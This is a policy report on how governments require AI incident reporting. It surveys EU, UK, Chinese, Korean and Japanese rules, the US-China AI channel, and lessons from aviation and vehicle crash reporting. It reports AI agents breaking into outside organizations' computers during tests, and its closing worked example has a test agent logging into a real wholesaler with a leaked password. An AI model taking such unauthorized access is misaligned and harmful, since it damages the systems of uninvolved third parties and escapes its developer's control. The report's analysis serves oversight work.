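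The office had said that it would continue to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers if those were not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

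The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the safety requests had gone to developers of some of the most advanced models. She said the office had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

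These may well be the August requests. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that they dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which closely matches what the office asked for in August. News accounts do not show whether the office also asked when each company had discovered its incident and whom it had told. The Commission had not announced any breach of the Act or any fine by then.

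A fine could also have political costs. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reported. The Commission had needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share only in June.

### The industry's objections

Companies complain most about vague wording. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or only loosely described, which makes it hard to build a reporting procedure. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting either, and that this gives companies some leeway.

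The European Commission drafted a guide to Article 73 with definitions and practical examples. The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on the draft until 7 November. The draft would be little help to a frontier developer because it does not cover reports under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Developers of general-purpose models instead have the Code, the reporting form and their discussions with the AI Office.

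Companies also worry about incriminating themselves. The Commission's position, like the Code's, is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with EU data-protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The assurance is weaker than the legal protection in the AI Incident Reporting Act before the US Congress.

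Critics also complain that one event may require reports under several laws. Article 73 partly addresses this by requiring fewer reports from providers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. The Commission also says it wants its scheme to match the OECD's reporting framework where possible. The Omnibus has given makers of high-risk systems more time to prepare.

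## What do other governments require, and do they tell one another?

Britain, China, South Korea and Japan all require reports of some break-ins or data leaks, but mainly from the organization that suffered them. None of the four clearly requires a frontier developer to report, within a fixed time, that its own model has entered someone else's computers.

Governments also have few ways to warn each other. They compare test methods and agree on reporting forms, but most of this helps them learn from incidents long after they happen. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. By late November neither had publicly explained how it would work.

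### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. An organization that loses control of personal data must usually tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, within 72 hours of learning of it. Operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, must also tell their own regulators about serious disruptions within 72 hours. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a British company in July, the company might have had to report the attack, but OpenAI probably would not have.

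The government instead relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI lacks direct regulatory powers. It therefore cannot order a company to hand over an agent's logs, but it has expertise that developers want. In July it had more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart, and a far larger budget. OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

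AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. A developer that called AISI about an incident could therefore reach both the technical experts and Downing Street, though it would be up to the developer whether to call.

In June 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the government start by recording incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build a central capacity to monitor and investigate incidents. This would have helped ministers see patterns across regulators, but frontier developers would not have had to report failed tests without a separate legal duty.

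Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but in office it has not passed such a law. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed requiring the operators of services hit by serious cyberattacks, rather than AI developers, to give a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

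### China

China has much shorter deadlines. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued national measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November. They bind "network operators", a term that includes almost any organization that runs a network in China or provides services through one.

The measures divide incidents into four grades and require reports of the top three. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. How long the operator has after discovering the incident depends on what it runs:

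- An operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, has one hour to tell its sector regulator and the police.
- A central government or Communist Party body has two hours to tell its own cybersecurity office.
- Any other operator has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office.

The recipients must pass the most serious cases to the national authorities within another half hour or hour. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report what it has and add the rest later. The operator must send a final report, including the cause and the lessons, within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Officials may reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, and they can impose a heavier penalty on one that hid an incident.

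If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and the attack had been serious enough, it would have had to report the attack to a provincial office on the day it was detected, though the report would still have described the attacker as unknown. The American rule that CISA is finishing would allow 72 hours.

It is less clear what a Chinese developer would have to report if its own model carried out the attack. The measures do not single out AI models, but they include software defects and human error among the possible causes of an incident. A developer whose agent damaged the developer's own network would therefore presumably have to report the damage if it was serious enough. If the agent damaged another company's network, the duty to report would most naturally fall on that company.

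China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content in a model's output to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rules cover services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that has not reached the public. A chatbot's illegal answer may therefore be easier to classify as reportable than a break-in by an experimental agent.

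### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on companies responsible for the largest AI models. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as California's, and adds other conditions. The companies must identify and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents. They must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

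The act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident to the ministry. A company could probably describe a sound monitoring system without listing everything the system had detected. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to correct the problem. A company that defies such an order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a frontier developer. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

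The act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large ones must appoint a representative in the country, which would at least give officials someone to contact. A separate Korean law requires online service providers to report intrusions into their own systems within 24 hours.

Japan relies more on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, requires the government to analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act has no penalties and sets no deadline for reporting an incident. Officials can ask a developer what happened, and a company that cares about its reputation in Japan will probably answer, but the law does little to help officials learn of incidents they haven't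 already heard about.

| Country | Who must report a break-in or leak | Deadline and recipient | Duty on a developer whose model attacks someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Organizations that hold personal data; operators of essential services | 72 hours, to the data or sector regulator | No general duty |
| China | Network operators, above a threshold of harm | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Unclear |
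| South Korea | Online service providers | 24 hours, to the science ministry or the internet security agency | Monitoring and response for the largest models; no incident deadline |
| Japan | Businesses that hold personal data, for serious leaks | A first report in about 3 to 5 days, to the data regulator | Cooperation with the government; no incident deadline |

The EU's AI Act is closer to what was needed in the July break-in, because it makes the company that provides the model responsible for reporting incidents, though it is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models.

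### A common form

Suppose a developer in California discovers that its agent has taken files from a ministry in Seoul through a hacked server in London. Three governments may each receive a report, with different dates and descriptions of the damage. If the reports had the same fields, the governments could more easily tell that they were about the same incident.

The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 has 29 items in eight groups: basic facts such as the date and a description; the harm; the people and environment affected; the economic setting; the data; the model; the system's task and output; and any other information. A country can adopt the items in its own reporting system and still decide who has to report and when.

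The framework helps people learn from incidents afterward, but it does not deliver urgent notices. A researcher could use reports in this form to compare, for example, how often AI agents harm hospitals in different countries. The framework would not have alerted Australia to the intrusion into its Medicare portal, because someone at OpenAI still had to decide to send the email.

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is slower still. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and the framework grew out of it. The code asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among companies, governments, researchers and civil society. Companies show how they follow the code by filling in an OECD questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and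 the OECD publishes their answers.

About 20 organizations filed in the first round, published in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. The answers describe companies' general procedures, so a government can use them to check whether a developer has a plan for incidents, but not to learn that an incident is under way. OpenAI, for example, filed 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

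### The network of AI institutes

The government bodies that test AI models have their own network. It began in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

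The network's members run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in several languages, and compare their methods. Their staff know one another, so a British tester who saw an agent attack a Japanese company could call a colleague in Tokyo. But the network has no published procedure for urgent notices and no desk staffed around the clock, and China is not a member. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI also had a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, but it did not commit them to passing on incident reports.

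Governments have channels for contacting one another urgently that predate modern AI. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, each member country keeps a contact point available day and night to help with investigations, for example by preserving computer records before somebody deletes them. The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia are all members. Police in one of these countries could use the network to secure an American developer's logs after a break-in, but they would first have to suspect a crime and have some idea where to look.

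### The request about British testers

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

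A senior American official gave two reasons, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason has some merit. If a model is good at finding unknown software flaws, each additional organization that holds it is another place where someone might steal or misuse it. The government may reasonably want time to repair its own systems first. But AISI was already one of the most experienced testers of these models, and American officials risked losing the warnings it might have given them.

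Earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had written to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That is harder to reconcile with the claim about every new model, though both accounts could be true if American officials had reviewed Astra first. Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to some US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It is unclear whether it did so because of the White House's request.

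The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly, presenting AISI as a body that could play a leading role in AI safety worldwide. He called for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the dispute and said they were working closely with Washington.

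On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had responded to Reuters by then, and the report gives no reason for the change.

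The request concerned access to models, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from telling Britain about an incident. But it could have weakened Britain's response, because without access to the model responsible, AISI could not have rerun it to check the developer's explanation. No British law compels access, so Britain's knowledge of American models depends on the goodwill of the developers and, as the episode showed, of the US government.

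### What the United States and China agreed

After the May summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States, but the United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

In September, after three days of talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

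This time the published accounts differ mainly in their vocabulary. The White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". Three days after the summit, a ministry spokesman still used the term "AI" and said China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

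The difference may not matter much while American officials use "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. If the United States later adopts a narrower legal definition, the two sides might disagree about which systems the channel covers.

A bigger problem is that neither statement defines an incident. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of the US and China alerting each other to "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That suggests a threshold, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain where it lay, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

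### What the channel could carry

Such a channel might help if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how, in that case, either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

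Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government calls the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

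Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about, and it isn't clear that either government has a system that would catch an accident like July's.

Even a well-informed government might hesitate to call, because a useful warning could reveal what its best models can do or which of its systems are weak. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The recipient would also have to believe that the attack was an accident, which may be difficult because each country accuses the other of deliberate hacking. Trump said after the May summit that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had brought up American ones.

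### From September to late November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called for better communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

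Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Such a commitment would be important, but it concerns how armies deliberately use AI, so it would not help either side report an accident.

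The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led the first round of the dialogue in September, and that the next, due on 27 November, would work out further details of cooperation. Chinese and American officials had by then spent several weeks settling the agenda and participants. Public accounts up to late November do not mention a working contact point or any alert sent through the channel.

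## What makes an incident reporting system work?

Governments have collected reports of accidents and near misses in aviation and medicine for decades. Experience there favours two separate schemes. One is compulsory and covers serious events, with a clear trigger for reporting and a penalty for failing to report. The other is voluntary and covers near misses, and is run by people who can't punish anyone. The compulsory scheme should transfer to AI fairly well, but the voluntary one may not, because there are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to hide which one had sent a report.

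In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed the literature on nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, and compared reporting systems by seven features, such as who reports and what happens afterwards. They found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold somebody responsible for them, because people are less candid when they could be fined. They did not work out whether the benefits of reporting would exceed the costs for AI.

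### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

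The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. A pilots' union told the FAA that pilots would not report to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over because it has no such power, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

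Anyone in aviation can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender with questions. They then cut off the strip with the sender's name and address and return it as proof of submission. After that, they destroy the original and keep a version without identifying details. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing taxiway marking, they alert whoever can fix it, but ASRS can't order a repair.

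The sender also gets limited protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

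By April 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. When the year's total rose above 100,000 in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that the staff do not verify the reports.

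Accident investigation, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's willingness to come forward. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that pilots and airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain other events, and may have to send follow-up reports. NTSB investigators examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, determine the probable cause and publish it. The NTSB has no regulatory power either, but it names the airline.

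AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood Research did similar work after the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI invited them and set the limits of their inquiry.

### Why ASRS would be hard to copy

ASRS protects individuals. It receives thousands of reports a month, so an account of a misread clearance could have come from any of many pilots. If an AI version published a report about 700 agents attacking a website during a hacking test, removing the company's name would do little to hide its identity, because readers would have only a few companies to choose from and the victim might already know which one it was.

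An individual engineer might be easier to keep anonymous than a company, since frontier developers employ thousands of people. But perhaps ten of them worked on a particular test, and their employer would know who they were. The FAA can also offer pilots a valuable waiver of penalties, because it controls their licences. AI engineers have no government licence to lose and probably worry most about their employer, so whistleblower law would help them more than such a waiver.

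The terms of ASRS would also have excluded some of the most important AI incidents of 2026, which involved breaking into computers. That may be a crime, and the FAA's waiver does not cover crimes.

Even a neutral operator may fail to attract reports. NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and that some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because the developers compete intensely and share little about their models. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help the FAA run some of its other voluntary programmes.

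### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand reports from car makers, and in 2021 it used this power to issue an order on automated driving. The order gave 108 companies 24 hours to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

NHTSA has since relaxed the deadline. A company now has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This applies only if the automated system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. For systems that do all the driving, companies must also report within five days any crash in which a vehicle has to be towed away, and must report some less serious crashes monthly.

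Two features of the order would be useful for AI. It covers makers of prototype vehicles, so a company can't leave a crash on a public road unreported just because the car was still being tested. The deadline starts when the company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts", according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not put off reporting until it finished investigating.

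NHTSA estimates that the order takes companies a combined 19,208 hours of work a year. It publishes the reports with the companies' names, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone, because companies don't have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI, where a raw count of incidents doesn't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used. A developer should therefore state how many runs it searched as well as how many incidents it found.

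A car crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, but an AI agent can log into a stranger's computer and leave without anyone noticing. An AI reporting rule would therefore depend much more than a crash reporting rule does on developers reading their own records.

### Medical devices and missing reports

A reporting system can fail badly when the people who see problems have no duty to report them, as happened with medical devices. In 1986 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers had to report problems, but hospitals did not. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries.

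That figure is old, and the change in the law makes it a poor guide to hospitals now. But the FDA still relied heavily on compulsory reports decades later. A 2015 analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimated that device manufacturers had submitted 90% of the reports in the agency's central database, as the law required them to.

An AI developer is better placed than a device maker to discover an incident, because the records of what an agent did are often on the developer's own computers. Under-reporting could still be serious if the developer does not search those records. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its break-ins.

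### Harm or near miss

If a reporting system had required United to share its near miss in 1974, the TWA crew might have known about the dangerous approach. Near misses are also much more common than accidents, so they offer more to learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. International aviation rules already require no-blame investigations of near misses, and banking rules treat them as evidence of risk, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

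In 2026, NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses. It said this would increase the burden on companies and conflict with its aim of collecting the kinds of reports that have most helped its investigations. The same problem would be worse in AI, where a single experiment can produce thousands of attempts to get around a restriction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that a reporting system for agents needs ways to filter out worthless reports.

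The trigger for reporting must be clear, whichever one a law uses. Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited vague rules on safety defects by denying that problems were related to safety. In one case, the company later recalled cars for the same problem. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari's study of state data breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

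An exemption for AI tests could easily become a similar loophole, since so many incidents in 2026 began in tests. The best trigger for compulsory reporting is probably a model entering someone else's system without authorization, whether or not it causes damage. Most other near misses could be reported to a voluntary scheme.

### A fixed deadline or "immediately"

A requirement to report "immediately" suits an emergency. If an agent is moving through a hospital's network, a developer with 72 hours to report might spend two days polishing a document. But the requirement is hard to enforce because a company can always claim that it needed longer to check. The SI Force's demand in October had this weakness.

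A fixed deadline makes it clear when a report is late. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that mature reporting regimes outside AI combine a deadline with a named authority and fines. Such rules are rare for AI. Of the study's 105 findings on serious incident reporting, 78 were that a jurisdiction had no rule.

A very short deadline can make reports worse, and NHTSA warns that first reports may be incomplete. NHTSA extended its deadline from one day to five as one of several changes meant to reduce the burden on companies, so the extension doesn't show that one day was impossible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

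Wei and Heim prefer that companies report severe incidents in two stages, with a quick notice first and a fuller report once they have investigated. This seems right for break-ins too, since the victim may have to change a password the same day, while the root cause can wait. A developer could also decide beforehand which events count as incidents, as *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends, following the example of aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms.

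### One recipient or several

A developer should not have to work out which of several offices to contact during an emergency. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives companies one place to report events such as chemical spills and railway accidents, then passes each report to the right agencies. By contrast, federal cybersecurity reporting was split among 22 agencies in 2023, with at least 45 requirements between them, some of which overlapped. The voluntary AI hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed for the Federation of American Scientists would, like the National Response Center, have had a single operator, probably NIST.

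But a single channel doesn't reach everyone who could report an incident. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

Reporting systems for AI incidents will probably need several sources too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has therefore proposed a hybrid framework with compulsory reports from organizations, voluntary reports and reports from citizens.

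These proposals are compatible. Developers could send compulsory notices to one office, which would forward them, while victims, researchers and employees could report through their own channels. Forwarding matters because an office that did not share the notices would be of little use to a victim in another country.

### Confidentiality or publication

Other developers can't fix a fault they have never heard of. ASRS deals with this by publishing a monthly newsletter and a database of reports with names removed. NHTSA publishes the company's name and most of the report, but lets the company ask to withhold three items, including the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that researchers may need this description to understand what happened.

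Early publication can do harm, though. Attackers could use a published account of a break-in to exploit the flaw before the victim fixes it, and companies may report less if they expect their trade secrets to be published. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and to courts. It also suggests replacing most free text with categories, each broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports.

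There are so few frontier developers that categories broad enough to hide the company might reveal almost nothing about the incident. It would be more honest to stop hiding the company's name in compulsory reports and protect only the victim's identity, personal data and any unfixed flaw. The authority could publish the rest after the victim had made repairs.

### Penalties or protection

The FAA went six months without receiving a report, which is good evidence that people who report incidents need protection. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to keep fewer records. This would be a serious problem in AI, where the agent's log may be the only evidence of what happened.

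Evidence also supports legal pressure. Kesari found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. If reporting always protected developers from punishment, a developer could keep running a dangerous test and report each break-in.

European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. It requires identifying details to be removed from reports. It also requires a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends something similar for the EU's AI rules.

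Frontier developers should be penalized mainly for failing to report incidents. A law could fine a company for reporting late, hiding facts or destroying logs, and limit the use of a promptly filed report as evidence, much as the AI Incident Reporting Act would. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that regulators give companies "good faith" credit for reporting near misses, which might appeal to companies that expect to have a serious incident someday.

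### Who analyses the reports

ASRS is useful because its analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics who can recognize a hazard and know what to ask. An AI reporting office would need people who can read an agent's log. It would also have to avoid a conflict of interest that Wei and Heim describe in some regulators, which have a reason not to look for incidents that would make their own supervision look poor.

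A regulator's big advantage is that it can act on the reports it receives. NHTSA can open an investigation and, if it finds a safety defect, have the vehicles repaired or taken off the road, whereas ASRS can only ask someone else to act.

Among American agencies, CAISSI comes closest to NASA's role because it can't fine anyone. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, so a developer might well doubt that CAISSI would keep a voluntary report to itself.

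Britain's AISI might win developers' trust more easily because it has the expertise and no regulatory powers. In *AI incident reporting*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane wanted reports to show quickly how AI was going wrong. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre followed in September 2025 with a report on Britain's preparedness for AI security incidents, including disruption to critical infrastructure. Unlike a research database, an office that handled such emergencies would need staff on call at night.

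### A worked notice

Suppose that in March 2027 the medicine agent is being tested again in its mock hospital. It can't find a price in the mock ordering system, so it goes onto the internet, finds a password someone left in public computer code, and logs into the stock system of a real medicine wholesaler. It reads some records but changes nothing.

The developer discovers this six days later, at 09:40 UTC on 9 March. It sends a first notice at 14:30 the same day and a full report on 8 April, 30 days after the discovery. Many of the fields come from the European, OECD and CSET templates that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares. That paper warns that dates in such reports can be ambiguous, so each date here has a label showing whether the developer knows it or has estimated it.

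| Field | First notice, due within 24 hours | Full report, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The developer's name, with an engineer and a lawyer who can answer at any hour | The same people, and the executive who approved the report |
| Event | An agent under test logged into a wholesaler's stock system without permission | The agent used a password from public code, read 41 stock records and logged out |
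| Time of event | 3 March, about 02:00 UTC (estimated) | 3 March, 02:07 to 02:31 UTC (known from both companies' logs) |
| Discovery | 9 March, 09:40 UTC (known) | The same, but an automatic alert at 06:00 UTC on 4 March had described the login, and an engineer had dismissed it |
| AI system | An unreleased model with internet access | Model version, instructions, tools and permissions; no other agents took part |
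| Affected party | The wholesaler's name; the developer telephoned it at 11:15 UTC on 9 March | The wholesaler's own account, and the names of three companies where the agent tried to log in and failed |
| Harm | None known; the wholesaler is checking | No altered orders and no patient data; the wholesaler spent 60 hours investigating |
| Current danger | The developer has stopped the test, but the password still works | The wholesaler changed the password on 9 March |
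| Cause | Unknown | A software update had switched off the filter that limited the agent to approved websites |
| Scale | One login known; search not finished | One login and three failed attempts in 2,400 runs |
| Evidence | The developer has kept the model and its logs | A list of the records, any gaps in them, and how investigators can get access |
| Repairs | Test stopped | Staff now check the filter before each run, and alerts about outside logins go to the security team |
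| Confidential details | The wholesaler's name and the location of the password | A version for publication, with a reason for each deletion |

The first notice is short enough to write in an hour or two, and it leaves the cause blank because a guess could mislead people. The most urgent entry is that the password still works. An official should call the wholesaler at once to confirm that it understands the problem and is changing the password. The official could also ask whether any medicine orders look wrong, and warn the health authorities if they do. The notice gives no reason to alarm hospitals or the public yet.

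The official would also want the developer to keep the test stopped and preserve the model so that someone else can run it later. The official cannot decide from the first notice alone whether the developer was careless.

The full report makes that decision possible, mainly because it includes the alert on 4 March. If the deadline starts when the developer understands what happened, the first notice arrived on time, in under five hours. Under a definition like NHTSA's, the developer received information about the login on 4 March, so the notice was due by 06:00 on 5 March and arrived more than four days late. The official could fine the developer for the delay, or accept that one engineer made an honest mistake and check that the new alerts work.

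The official can also tell the three other companies to check their systems, and warn other developers that a software update may switch off an internet filter without anyone noticing. That warning doesn't need to name the wholesaler or explain where the password was. If the explanation of the cause is convincing and the repairs work, the official can let the test restart. If the logs have gaps or the model can't be run again, it would be better to send an investigator first.
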